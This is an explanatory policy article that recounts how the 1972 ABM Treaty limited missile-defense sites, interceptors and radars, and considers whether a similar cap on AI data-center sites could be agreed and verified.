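# The ABM Treaty's limits on missile defense sites, and whether AI data-center sites could be capped the same way

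## Why the superpowers limited missile defense by place

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two places against long-range nuclear missiles, but banned nationwide defenses. A 1974 protocol cut this to one place each, Moscow for the Soviets and the missile fields near Grand Forks, North Dakota, for the Americans. Could states agree on a similar site cap for artificial intelligence (AI), limiting the number of places where each may house large amounts of AI computing? Other states would have to be able to check compliance, and the cap would have to slow the development that worries its supporters.

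Counting places made sense in 1972 because of what the hardware could do.

### What an ABM system did

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fires its engines for a few minutes, then releases a warhead that coasts through space and falls back through the atmosphere onto its target. The whole flight takes about half an hour. An ABM system had to find the warhead, predict its path and destroy it in that time. The American system's basic components were two types of radar, two types of missile and a data-processing system, according to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *SENTINEL-SAFEGUARD* (1973).

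*Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, explains how the parts would work together. A large Perimeter Acquisition Radar would detect the warheads at very long range, early enough for computers to work out their trajectories. A smaller Missile Site Radar would then control the interceptors. Both were phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can therefore track many objects at once. An earlier American design, Nike-Zeus, used radars that turned mechanically, and a large attack would have overwhelmed them.

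The Spartan interceptor would launch first and was designed to reach more than 400 nautical miles (about 740 km) from its launcher. It did not need to hit its target, because its nuclear warhead would emit enough X-rays to destroy an unprotected warhead 10 to 100 miles away, or a hardened one 5 to 10 miles away. In space, light decoys travel as fast as real warheads, so a second missile, the Sprint, would wait until the air had slowed the decoys and exposed the warheads among them. That left it very little time. The Sprint could climb to 80,000 feet in ten seconds, but its range was only 25 miles.

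McNamara had many doubts about missile defense. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, including the defender's own, could blind the radars. Programmers would have to anticipate everything that could happen in a battle that nobody could rehearse at full scale.

But the ranges mattered most for the treaty. A Sprint battery could protect a city or a cluster of missile silos, while about a dozen well-placed Spartan batteries could give the entire United States some protection. The number of sites therefore roughly measured how much of a country the defense covered, which was what the other side feared.

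### The argument against defending a whole country

American strategy rested on deterrence. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said this required an assured-destruction capability, meaning the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. He believed that the Soviet Union wanted the same capability. If so, an American defense that could blunt Soviet retaliation would force Moscow to add missiles until it could credibly retaliate again.

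In the 1966 memorandum he quantified this. His analysts estimated American deaths in an all-out war in 1976 that began with a Soviet strike, for two sizes of defense. They made each estimate twice, once with Soviet forces as projected and once assuming the Soviets responded by adding mobile ICBMs (200 against the smaller defense, 650 against the larger).

| American defense | Investment cost | U.S. deaths if the Soviets do not react | U.S. deaths if they do |
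|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 million | – |
| Nationwide, with extra protection for 25 cities | $9.9 billion | 15 million | 90 million |
| Nationwide, with extra protection for 50 cities | $19.4 billion | 10 million | 75 million |

The figures count only blast and fallout, and McNamara warned that small changes in the pattern of attack would shift them considerably. Even so, in these figures nearly all the benefit of the smaller defense disappears once the other side responds.

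McNamara estimated that the cost to the Soviets of offsetting an American missile defense depended on how many American deaths they thought were enough to deter an attack. If they thought 22 million were enough, they could offset four dollars of American defense with one dollar of missiles. At 44 million deaths the costs were equal, and at 66 million the Soviets would have had to spend $1.67 for each American dollar. The responses in the table restore retaliation to 70 million deaths or more, which puts them at the expensive end of his estimates. His conclusion therefore depended more on the Soviets' determination to respond than on a low cost of responding, and he called that determination a "virtual certainty."

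The United States had already reacted the way McNamara predicted the Soviets would. Over five or six years it had spent about $1.2 billion on devices to help its missiles get through a Soviet defense. It had also sped up work on Poseidon, a new submarine missile, and ordered Minuteman III ICBMs with three multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), or separately aimed warheads, each. Both steps were meant to guard against a full-scale Soviet ABM system and better Soviet missiles. McNamara called this pattern the "nuclear action-reaction phenomenon" in his September 1967 speech. The University of Toronto's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* quotes the phrase from the press release.

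The same memorandum also contains evidence to the contrary. American intelligence had just raised its forecast of Soviet ICBMs, from 500–800 by mid-1970 to 800–1,100 by mid-1971, while the United States had no missile defense, so Moscow had other reasons to build. A ban on defenses could remove one motive for more missiles. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, claimed little more than that when he told members of Congress in a June 1972 briefing that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems" (quoted in Burr, 2001, *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*).

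Another worry was that missile defenses could encourage a first strike. A defense too weak to stop a full attack might still cope with the weakened retaliation of a country that had already lost most of its missiles. The defense's owner would therefore have more reason to strike first in a crisis, and the other side would know it. According to *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr 2000), Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, argued in November 1969 that even a thin defense could grow into one that made a first strike easier.

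### The case for some defense

In the memorandum that rejected a shield against the Soviets, McNamara recommended a light ABM deployment for about $4 billion. It would stop a missile launched by accident and defend against an attack by China, which had tested nuclear weapons and might have a few dozen ICBMs by the mid-1970s. He estimated that a Chinese attack with 25 missiles would kill five million Americans without the defense and none with it. In an attack with 75 missiles, he estimated that the defense would cut deaths from ten million to one million.

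The light system could also protect American missiles. McNamara calculated that if the Soviets improved their forces faster than expected, only 90 of the 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs might survive an attack in 1974 without the defense, compared with 280 with it. Silos are far easier to defend than cities because the defender can accept losing many of them and can ignore warheads that will miss. Nixon made this point when he announced his own system in March 1969. He said in the White House's *Press Conference No. 4* (1969) that even a heavy defense of cities would leave 30 to 40 million dead, whereas a defense of the deterrent "need not be perfect."

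Defending silos is also compatible with deterrence, since it preserves retaliation instead of blocking it. But the equipment was weak, and Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, found in the Nixon archives that the system's own builders doubted it. Bell Laboratories, the prime contractor, warned in April 1970 that Safeguard would meet its specifications but contribute very little. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save just 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack. Each site depended on a single Missile Site Radar, kept from an earlier design meant to stop a small Chinese attack, and destroying that radar would disable the site.

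Some objections to limiting defenses were strategic or moral rather than technical. Kissinger privately told Nixon in May 1969 that an ABM ban was probably not in the American interest, because a president facing stronger Soviet retaliation might lose resolve in a crisis. The U.S. Army's *Senate ratifies ABM Treaty* recounts that the Senate approved the treaty 88 to 2 in August 1972, and that the two dissenters called it immoral for a government to give up an available means of protecting its people. The deterrence argument works against their objection only if the other side's response would have eliminated that protection.

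### What each side had in 1969

The Soviets had a partly built system around Moscow. In 1966 McNamara described six complexes under construction about 45 nautical miles from the city center, each with 16 launchers for a large interceptor that Western analysts called Galosh. Work went slowly. NZPA-Reuter's *Nixon's A.B.M. Case Helped* reported that in March 1970 Melvin Laird, by then the secretary of defense, said the fourth of eight planned sites was nearly complete. Four sites of 16 launchers make 64, close to the figure of 67 Nixon had given a year earlier.

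The Americans had planned a missile defense system but had no working site. In 1967 Johnson had approved a thin nationwide system called Sentinel, with sites near Boston, Chicago and other cities. Residents objected to nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs, and critics called the bases "megaton magnets." Nixon moved the sites away from the cities and renamed the system Safeguard. It was to have about 900 interceptors and 19 radars at up to 12 sites, four of them beside Minuteman missile fields. Construction was to begin at two of those fields, near Grand Forks and near Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

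Safeguard's supporters disagreed about its purpose. In a March 1969 memo that Spinardi quotes, Kissinger described two camps to Nixon. One wanted to protect only the missiles, for fear of an arms race. The other saw Safeguard as a first step toward defending the country against the Soviet Union and expected to ask for city defenses later. Semenov worried that thin systems would grow, and the second camp had roughly that in mind.

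Congress nearly stopped the project. On August 6, 1969, the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith of Maine that would have cut off money for Safeguard but not for research on other ABM systems. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, as Time's *Moving Ahead, Nixon Style* pointed out. Historians often credit Vice President Spiro Agnew with saving the program by breaking the tie, but his vote only changed the count to 50–51. A second amendment, which would have allowed research but no deployment, lost 49–51 the same day, according to Voteview's *91st Congress > Senate > Vote 55*.

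### The arms talks

The treaty came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. At a summit in June 1967, McNamara had failed to persuade the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defense. In 1968 the two governments agreed to negotiate, but the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks, which opened in Helsinki on November 17, 1969. According to Garrity and Mahan's *Nixon and Arms Control*, the Soviets by then wanted an agreement on ABM systems alone, which would have left them free to keep building offensive missiles. Nixon and Kissinger insisted on linking ABM limits to limits on offensive missiles and used Safeguard as leverage. In May 1972 the governments signed the ABM Treaty, which had no end date, and a five-year freeze on certain offensive forces. The proposed number of permitted sites changed several times during the negotiations.

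Three terms from this period recur in discussions of site limits. *National technical means* are a state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which it uses to check compliance without entering the other state's territory. *Breakout* is a move from permitted forces to prohibited ones faster than the other side can respond. *Lead time* is the period between the first observable step toward a prohibited capability and its operation. Breakout is worthwhile only if the lead time is shorter than the time the other side needs to notice and respond. ABM systems had long lead times. McNamara expected even the light American system to take four and a half years from a decision in January 1967 to first operation, and nearly seven to completion.

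The limits of remote observation were already clear in 1966. American analysts could count the complexes around Moscow, including a seventh where work had stopped. They had also located at least 22 complexes of another Soviet system, called Tallinn, and could describe its launchers and radars, but they could not agree on whether the system was meant to shoot down missiles or aircraft.

### AI data centers and the idea of limiting them

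An AI data center is a building or group of buildings that holds thousands of AI chips, together with the power, cooling and network links that let the chips work as one machine. AI chips are processors built for the calculations used to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, over a huge body of examples, until its outputs improve. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes:

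training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second would perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days if they ran at 40 percent of that speed.

More training compute has generally produced more capable models, though better algorithms and data matter too. Some people want governments to agree on limits because they fear a race toward systems that nobody can reliably control, or that would give one state a decisive military advantage. They want the limits to apply to rivals at the same time, since a company or country that slowed down alone might fall behind. They favor restricting computing hardware because an outsider might find and count chips, buildings and power lines, while an algorithm can be copied in seconds.

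## The two permitted areas and their interceptor caps

Article III of the ABM Treaty (1972) barred each side from deploying ABM systems or their components except in two circular areas, each with a radius of 150 km. One was centered on the national capital, and the other contained ICBM silos. In each area, a side could have up to 100 launchers and up to 100 interceptors "at launch sites," plus a limited set of radars.

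Article III centers one circle on the capital but requires only that the other contain silos. It does not name a missile field or specify how many silos the circle must contain. According to *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements Regarding the Treaty* (1972), the U.S. delegation declared on the day of signing that its silo circle would be centered in the Grand Forks field.

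The figure of 100 came up well before the final bargaining. The Department of Defense's *Limitations on Modern ABM Radar Complexes* (October 1971) describes a State Department position that already assumed a Moscow system of 100 launchers. The Soviets then had about 64, so the cap let them finish that system and add some more launchers. The number was still small compared with the forces it would face. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, projected that new multiple-warhead missiles would bring the Minuteman force to about 2,100 warheads. Even with both areas full, the Soviets would have had about one interceptor for every ten of those warheads, not counting missiles on submarines.

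### Banned unless permitted

A list of places that each side had to leave undefended, such as its large cities, would have been much harder to enforce than a limit of two permitted areas, because long-range interceptors protect places far from where they stand. A Spartan battery hundreds of kilometers from Chicago might still have helped to defend the city, and the United States could have claimed that the battery was there to protect something else. Settling any dispute would have required knowing a battery's range and purpose, which satellites cannot photograph. Each side could also have legally defended any place the drafters forgot to list.

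To show a violation of Article III, the other side had to establish only that an object was an ABM component and that it stood outside the permitted circles. Its purpose did not matter. The rule also covered equipment that nobody had yet invented. The Department of State (1972), in its explanation of the treaty for Nixon and the Senate, noted that Article III permits only interceptors, launchers and radars, so a new device that could replace one of them could not legally be deployed anywhere.

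A ban on ABM components is hard to apply when it is unclear whether a launcher is one, as the American disagreement over the Tallinn system had shown. Article II therefore covered equipment built and deployed for an ABM role, as well as equipment of any type "tested in an ABM mode." In April 1972 the American delegation gave examples of such a test, including firing an interceptor at a target that flies like a strategic missile, or to an altitude unsuited to hitting aircraft. The Soviets did not agree to these examples, which are recorded only as an American statement. Article VI also banned giving antiaircraft missiles the ability to stop strategic missiles.

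### The geometry

A circle of 150 km radius covers a good deal of ground:

area = π × 150² ≈ 70,700 square km

A circle with a 150 km radius is about the size of the Republic of Ireland, and four times the area of a circle with a 75 km radius (about 17,700 square km). Two circles with a 150 km radius would cover about 1.4 percent of the United States and 0.6 percent of the Soviet Union.

The circles limited where the equipment could stand, but the area it could defend also depended on the interceptors' range. The short-range Sprint could reach about 40 km, so one battery could cover at most 5,000 square km, or a fourteenth of the circle. Covering the whole circle with Sprints would have taken at least 14 batteries, and the cap of 100 would have allowed about seven interceptors for each. A Spartan could reach about 740 km and meet warheads far outside the circle, so for long-range interceptors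 the cap mattered more than the radius.

Article III does not say how far apart the two areas must be. Without a further rule, the Soviets could have chosen a missile field close enough to Moscow for the two circles to touch. Together the circles would have made a zone 600 km long with 200 interceptors, enough for a fairly dense defense of the region around the capital. Burr shows from the declassified record that American negotiators worried the Soviets would do this and asked for wording that put the missile-field areas west of the Mississippi and east of the Urals. The Soviets refused to mention any geographic areas, probably for domestic political reasons.

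The two sides settled on a distance instead. Agreed Statement C, one of the interpretations that the heads of the delegations initialed alongside the treaty, puts the centers of each side's two areas at least 1,300 km apart. This leaves a wide gap between the edges:

gap = 1,300 − 150 − 150 = 1,000 km

The two sides haggled over the exact distance. In the American *Memorandum of Conversation* from the May 1972 summit, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev says that 1,200 km would be fine, and Nixon answers with 1,500. Those distances would have left gaps of 900 and 1,200 km between the two areas, and Burr considers the differences among the proposed figures unimportant. In practice, the rule restricted only the Soviets, who could no longer use a missile field near Moscow as their second area. Grand Forks is roughly 1,900 km from Washington, so the American locations already met the requirement.

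Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* describes the purpose of the separation as preventing an effective regional defense zone or the beginnings of a nationwide system. The separation worked well against short-range interceptors, which could not cover the 1,000 km between the areas. It worked less well against long-range ones. Two Spartans on the facing edges of the circles could each reach 740 km toward the other, so their ranges would overlap. An interceptor's range in space does not translate directly into the area it can protect on the ground, but some thin coverage between the areas was possible. Only the small number of interceptors and the limits on radars kept that coverage from being significant.

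### How the two sides arrived at two areas

The United States changed its offer repeatedly. The main proposals in Burr's documents were:

| Date | Proposed by | American areas | Soviet areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States | Washington | Moscow |
| August 1970 | United States | None (offered as an alternative) | None |
| March 1971 | United States | Four missile fields | Moscow |
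| July 1971 | United States | Washington or three missile fields | Moscow or three missile fields |
| August 1971 | United States | Washington or two missile fields | Moscow or two missile fields |
| September 1971 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |
| Early April 1972 | Soviet Union | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and two missile fields |
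| April 1972 | United States | One missile field, plus Washington or another field | One missile field, plus Moscow or another field |
| May 1972 (treaty) | Both | Washington and one missile field | Moscow and one missile field |

Nixon and Kissinger probably expected the Soviets to reject the capital-only offer, because they believed that Moscow wanted a thin defense of the whole country. A rejection would have helped the administration get money from Congress for more Safeguard sites. Instead the Soviet delegation showed interest at once and confirmed its position in August 1970. Laird worried that the news would leak, because Congress was already reluctant to pay for a nationwide system and would be more reluctant if it learned that the Soviets would accept a capital-only limit.

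The administration was by then asking Congress for sites that its own offers would have forbidden. In February 1971, according to the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 97* (1971), Nixon decided to continue construction at Grand Forks and Malmstrom, start it at Whiteman in Missouri, and begin preparing a defense of Washington the following year. A capital-only agreement would have ruled out all three missile-field sites. The next month Nixon told his secretary of state, William Rogers, that he wanted an offer that matched the budget requests, which led to the 4-to-1 proposal. Nixon knew his negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept it, but he hoped it would make Soviet leaders fear that Safeguard was about to grow into a nationwide defense.

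The Soviets found the 4-to-1 offer absurd and asked why the Americans would not keep to the capital-only plan. The later offers of three missile fields and then two were formally equal, since either side could choose to defend missile fields rather than its capital. But the Soviets had already built most of a system around Moscow and would have had to tear it down to defend missile fields instead, so negotiators on both sides kept calling the offers 3-to-1 and 2-to-1.

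On August 30, 1971, Kissinger privately told Harold Brown, a physicist and former Air Force secretary on the American delegation, that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites." He said he insisted on the missile-field sites because the administration had asked Congress for them and because the demand put pressure on the Soviets to negotiate. He also said he could not understand how the United States had come to accept the capital-only option.

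Staff work from earlier that year supports his admission. Two of Kissinger's aides had written in January that, against the worst threat forecast for 1979, the four-site Safeguard would save only about ten more Minuteman missiles than no defense. They knew that a "hard-site" defense, designed only to protect silos, would work better, but thought pursuing it could mean giving up on an arms agreement.

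Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wanted no ABM systems on either side. In the summer of 1971, Nixon forbade the delegation to raise that idea again, although the State Department's political-military bureau still ranked it first among five possible outcomes the following January. A total ban would have been the simplest version of "banned unless permitted," because there would have been no circles to measure and no launchers to count inside them. It would also have required each government to abandon a project it was already building.

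By spring 1972, Nixon was willing to link the number of ABM sites to a separate dispute over submarine-launched missiles. *National Security Decision Memorandum 158* gave the delegation its instructions for the next round of talks in Helsinki. If the Soviets agreed to include those missiles in the freeze on offensive forces, the delegation could offer two areas for each side, with no more than 100 launchers and interceptors at either one. Each government could then defend two missile fields and leave its capital undefended.

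The last obstacle was that freedom to choose. In April the two delegations went cross-country skiing in Lapland, and on the flight back to Helsinki, Nikolai Kishilov and Oleg Grinevsky discussed the open issues with Raymond Garthoff, the American delegation's executive secretary, in what became known as the "Tundra talks." Kishilov said the Soviets objected to a second American missile field because their own fields contained fewer launchers, and that if the Americans wanted a second site, it should be Washington. Garthoff replied, as his personal view, that each side might have its capital and one missile field.

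The Soviet leadership treated Garthoff's personal view as an official American initiative. When Kissinger secretly visited Moscow on April 22, Brezhnev read him a note that set out the two areas, the 100 interceptors and the 150 km circles, and called it a "reflection of your proposal to us." Kissinger was annoyed and joked that Garthoff was an adviser to the Soviet delegation, but he accepted the two areas. Laird had already suggested something similar.

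His office then had to prepare for critics who would say that the treaty left the country with a "worthless" missile-field defense and a "useless" defense of Washington. Its briefing notes said that Grand Forks would provide operating experience that a test range could not, and that defending the capital would give the president more time to decide in a crisis. The Washington site would also reuse many components from Malmstrom, so it would cost only about $100 million more than finishing Malmstrom itself. But the notes mainly argued that the treaty was better than no treaty, because Congress would not pay for the full Safeguard system in any case, whereas the Soviets could have gone on to build a comprehensive one. On that view, the United States accepted the permitted sites to get an agreement, and how well they worked did not matter very much.

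### Why the radius grew to 150 km

The records from these months contain three different radii for the permitted areas. According to the Department of Defense, the American proposal of July 1971 allowed Moscow an area within 100 km of the city. The Tundra talks began from a radius of 75 km, and the treaty set it at 150 km.

The 75 km and 100 km figures applied to different areas, with the larger one for the capital. The Soviet launch complexes that McNamara had described already stood about 83 km from the center of Moscow, so a 75 km radius would have made them all illegal, but a 100 km radius included them. The Soviets still asked for 150 km around the capital, and Nixon's instructions for Helsinki already authorized the delegation to accept it.

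In the Tundra talks, the Soviets asked to double the 75 km radius allowed for missile fields. They wanted the two sides to be able to protect similar numbers of ICBMs. Each Soviet field had fewer launchers, so circles of equal size would give equal protection only if they were large enough to take in more of the scattered silos. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so a circle would contain four times as many silos if they were spread evenly. A week earlier, the Soviets had sought the same balance by asking for two missile-field areas to the Americans' one. A larger circle helped them without giving the two countries unequal numbers of areas, an inequality that would have been difficult to defend in the Senate.

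In Moscow, Kissinger resisted the 150 km radius, telling Brezhnev that it reflected one American delegate's thinking and not official policy. That was wrong for the capitals, since Nixon had already approved the figure. His claim had some basis for the missile fields, but the Americans accepted the radius there within weeks. The concession was small because the larger circle came with no extra interceptors, and a side that spread its 100 over a wider area would have had fewer to defend any one silo.

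### Closing the ways around the cap

The simplest way to get more defense under a limit of 100 launchers in each of two circles was to get more shots from each launcher. A launcher reloaded once during an attack could fire as many interceptors as two launchers. Article V therefore banned launchers that fire more than one interceptor at a time, and automatic or semi-automatic systems for rapid reloading. Agreed Statement E closed a similar gap by banning interceptors with more than one independently guided warhead. If each interceptor had carried three, 100 launchers could have attacked 300 targets. Slow reloading stayed legal, but it would not have helped much during a single large attack.

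A country could also make its launchers movable. A limit on the number of sites means little if trucks can carry the launchers elsewhere in a crisis, and launchers on ships, aircraft or satellites have no fixed site. Article V bans sea-based, air-based, space-based and mobile land-based ABM systems, in the exact words proposed in Nixon's instructions. In January 1972 the Americans asked the Soviets whether the ban covered every launcher and radar that was not of a permanent, fixed type, and in April the Soviet delegation replied that there was "a general common understanding."

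The treaty banned developing and testing mobile systems as well as deploying them. This matters because a fully tested mobile system might go from factory to field in months, with little construction for a satellite to see. If the treaty had banned only deployment, each side could have legally completed the slow work of development and testing, then deployed quickly in a breakout.

Test ranges needed an exception because Article VII let both sides modernize their permitted systems, which required testing new equipment. Article IV exempts ABM components at "current or additionally agreed" ranges, but allows each side only 15 launchers across all its ranges. Nixon had insisted in his instructions that this combined total be made clear. Without the limit, either government could have built a third site and called it a test range. The Americans identified their own ranges as White Sands in New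 Mexico and Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, and the Soviet range as Sary Shagan in Kazakhstan. The Soviets would not formally confirm the name, saying only that national technical means were good enough to identify the current ranges.

Article II counts components that are under construction, in testing, under repair or conversion, or mothballed, as well as those in operation. The State Department added that launchers used for training inside a deployment area also count toward the 100. If only working components had counted, a government could have built a third site almost to completion, or kept 100 finished launchers out of service, and claimed that it had deployed nothing. Counting unfinished sites also gave the other side more warning, because a violation began when construction of a launcher started, not years later when the site began to operate.

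This rule forced the United States to give up its unfinished site at Malmstrom, because it was the second American missile-field site and the treaty allowed only one. Article VIII required the Americans to dismantle it under procedures that the two sides would agree on. They also could not continue building it before ratification, because both governments had promised to do nothing in the meantime that the treaty would prohibit.

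The remaining way around the caps was through allies. Article III bars each side from deploying its own ABM systems outside the permitted areas, but it does not bind other countries. The United States could have sold interceptors to Canada, or the Soviet Union could have given them to Poland, and the recipient could have deployed them anywhere. Article IX forbids such transfers and repeats the ban on deployment abroad. Agreed Statement G extends the transfer ban to blueprints and technical descriptions made specially for building ABM systems.

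### Interceptors in storage

The cap on interceptors has a large gap because it applies only to those "at launch sites." No article limits how many a side could manufacture or store elsewhere. Article II counts mothballed interceptors as ABM components, but Article III bans only deploying components, not owning them. The rule on mobile systems also omits production, although Nixon had told his negotiators in August 1971 to seek a ban on producing such systems as well as on developing, testing and deploying them.

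Verification is the likely reason. Kissinger's office made this argument in its briefing notes about a different weapon, the multiple-warhead missiles that the two sides had failed to limit. The Americans had wanted to restrict testing and deployment, which they considered the easiest activities to verify. The Soviets had proposed limits on production but would not accept the on-site inspections needed to check them. Interceptors present the same difficulty, because satellite images can be used to count launchers in the ground but not missiles inside a factory.

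How much the gap mattered depends on the launchers, because an interceptor in a warehouse cannot shoot anything down. The ban on rapid reloading also made spare missiles nearly useless during an attack. A government planning to break out of the treaty could have saved time by secretly stockpiling interceptors, but it would still have had to build new launchers and radars in the open before it could use them.

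## Limits on radars, the slowest part to build

A large radar took longer to build than anything else a government would have had to build in the open before a breakout. The antenna of a phased-array radar is a flat face of many small elements that steer the beam together. It sits on a massive fixed building facing the part of the sky the radar will watch. Satellites could photograph that building for years before the radar worked.

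Work on the different components can go on at the same time, so the slowest one sets the lead time of the whole system:

lead time = the longest of (time for radars, time for launchers, time for interceptors)

Suppose radars take six years to build, and launchers and interceptors take two years each. A government that starts from nothing and builds all three at once needs six years. Already having the interceptors would not shorten that, but already having the radars would cut it to two years. The best preparation for a breakout would therefore be to build powerful radars across the country under some other label, such as air traffic control.

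Article I of the treaty bans a nationwide defense and also a "base" for one. The Department of State told Nixon that the ban on a base covered radars deployed for other purposes, if they could do ABM work and support a nationwide system.

The civilian staff of the secretary of defense felt most strongly about radars. In the Department of Defense paper of October 1971, their representative called the radar infrastructure "the fundamental element in controlling the expansion, clandestine or legal, of ABM systems." The conservative Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating*, which accuses Moscow of systematic violations, also describes battle-management radars as the component with the long lead time. A cap on AI data centers would be easier to enforce if the centers had a part as slow to build and as easy to see.

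### Measuring a radar's strength

The negotiators needed a way to tell a dangerous radar from a harmless one. They settled on radar potential, which *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* defines as a product:

radar potential = mean emitted power in watts × antenna area in square meters

Mean power is a radar's average output, including the time between pulses when it emits nothing. A radar that emits 100,000 watts during its pulses but transmits only 2.5 percent of the time has a mean power of 2,500 watts.

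The most important threshold in the treaty is a potential of three million. A radar with an antenna of 1,200 square meters reaches it at a modest power:

3,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 2,500 watts

A square antenna of that area would be about 35 meters on a side, and an electric kettle draws roughly 2,500 watts. Almost any long-range radar of that size would exceed the limit. An antenna of 100 square meters would reach the limit at 30,000 watts.

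Power and area appear as a product because they contribute equally to a radar's ability to search the sky. More power puts more energy on each target, and a larger antenna catches more of the echo. The signal spreads out on its way to the target and the echo spreads out again on its way back, so the energy that returns falls with the fourth power of the distance. For radars that search the same part of the sky in the same time, with equally good receivers, this gives:

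maximum range ∝ (mean power × antenna area)^(1/4)

Doubling the range therefore takes sixteen times the potential. The measure leaves out the receiver's sensitivity and the quality of the computers, so two radars with equal potential may perform quite differently.

Antenna area is also easier for another country to check than power. Analysts can measure an antenna in satellite photographs, even before the radar is finished. They have to infer the radar's power from the electrical supply and cooling equipment, or from signals they intercept once the radar is running, when most of the warning time has gone. A government could also put a weak transmitter behind a huge antenna, keep the product of power and area below three million, and install a stronger transmitter later without changing the outside of the building. Antenna size was therefore the better warning sign, although the legal limit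 depended on both numbers.

### Two areas, two sets of rules

Article III limits radars differently in the two permitted areas:

| | Around the capital | At the missile field |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Inside six circular complexes, each at most 3 km in diameter | Anywhere in the deployment area |
| Number of radars | No limit inside the complexes | Two large phased-array radars and 18 smaller radars |
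| Strength | No limit | Large radars comparable to the two at Grand Forks; each smaller radar below three million |

A circle 3 km in diameter covers about 7 square km, so the six complexes could occupy about 42 square km in total, or 0.06 percent of the capital's deployment area. Inside the complexes, a government could build as many radars as it wanted, with no limit on their power.

Confining the radars to small circles made them easy to disable. An attacker had at most six places to hit, and one large nuclear warhead could wreck most of the radars in each, unless the defender had hardened them heavily. Adding radars to a complex would increase capacity but do little to help the system survive an attack on that complex.

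Agreed Statement A made an exception for the mechanically turned ABM radars already working around Moscow, which the Soviets could keep even outside the six complexes. New mechanical radars, and phased-array ABM radars of any age, had to be inside the complexes.

The treaty allows two large phased-array radars at the missile field, "comparable in potential" to corresponding ones that were operational or under construction when the two sides signed. The U.S. Army's *SMDC History SALT Agreements Signed* links this wording to the Grand Forks site, which was not yet operational. Only that site's Perimeter Acquisition Radar and Missile Site Radar fit the description, so two American designs set the limit for the radars in any future Soviet defense of a missile field.

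Agreed Statement B sets the potential of the Missile Site Radar, the smaller of the two, at three million "for purposes of the Treaty," so nobody had to establish the radar's true output. The agreed statements give no figure for the larger Perimeter Acquisition Radar, so if the Soviets had built a counterpart, the two governments would have had to argue about what "comparable" meant.

The other 18 radars each had to have a potential below three million, so together they could have reached almost 54 million. There would have been about one radar for every five or six interceptors, and that many small radars could have ended Safeguard's dependence on a single Missile Site Radar.

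The Pentagon wanted to build small radars on a much larger scale. In *SALT -- Verification Panel Meeting, 9 February*, a memo to Kissinger, his aides Odeen and Sonnenfeldt (1972) describe its plan for a hard-site defense with at least 1,000 short-range interceptors and many short-range radars on each side. They warned that if the Soviets built such a defense at a missile field east of the Urals, they could extend its protection to about 12 percent of their population through cheating the United States could not detect. Meeting that concern required keeping the number of radars and interceptors low, as well as limiting the strength of each radar.

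### The dispute over radar complexes

The American proposal of July 27, 1971, would have frozen Soviet early-warning radars at those already operational or under construction. It would have confined new ABM radars to a small number of "modern ABM radar complexes," the origin of the 3 km circles. It would also have required both governments to agree before either built any other phased-array radar with a potential above one million.

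By October the agencies in Washington were arguing over the complexes. The State Department's representative disliked every option in the Pentagon's paper and proposed letting the Soviets build only the modern radars that a Moscow system of 100 launchers needed. He expected them to insist on at least two more Dog House-type antenna faces to cover other directions of attack. The State Department's *Abbreviations and Terms* describes the Dog House radars as large phased-array radars at Naro-Fominsk, near Moscow, that worked much like the Perimeter Acquisition Radar.

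State wanted the Soviets to put the new faces at the two locations that already had Dog House-type radars, but did not think a third location would be a serious problem. The radars would watch different sectors with little overlap, so an attacker could open a gap in coverage by destroying any one location. State would also have allowed modern engagement radars, which guide interceptors to their targets, at two new complexes and at four older ones that still used dish antennas. That makes eight complexes, or nine with a third Dog House location. State also suggested limiting the radars' power and antenna size, which the treaty does not do for radars around the capital.

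The defense secretary's staff wanted as few complexes as possible. They were willing to offer about six if the talks required it, but first wanted to know what the Soviets would accept on early-warning radars, other large radars and the definition of ABM testing. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which was responsible for such negotiations, also favored a low number, but would accept a compromise that kept the Moscow system vulnerable and prevented a radar base for a thick regional defense. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA reserved their positions.

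State's approach matched what the Soviets were likely to build anyway, but it depended on a judgment about how many radars 100 launchers needed. The Pentagon's approach gave analysts something simpler to count in satellite photographs. Odeen and Sonnenfeldt reported that by February 1972 the Soviets had accepted the idea of complexes and were hinting at six to eight, while the Americans still asked for four. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 158*, Nixon instructed the delegation to start at four and go to six if necessary.

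Six complexes were enough for the two Dog House locations, the two new complexes and two of the four older ones. Under Agreed Statement A, the Soviets could keep the dish radars at the other two older sites, but could replace them with phased-array radars only by giving up a complex elsewhere.

The Americans wanted complexes at the missile fields too. Nixon told the delegation to start with four for two fields and allowed up to six for each. If the Soviets still refused, the delegation could explore limits on the number and strength of radars instead, with strength capped at one million for all but the Safeguard radars. The treaty follows that fallback but raises the cap to three million.

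### From one million to three million

Limits on radars outside the permitted areas were harder to settle. The Americans wanted a veto over any new radar above one million, and the Soviets resisted any limit at all. The defense secretary's staff remained optimistic because the Soviets were now asking for limits on the radars that would defend missile fields, and the staff thought it would be illogical to limit those while leaving every other large radar unlimited.

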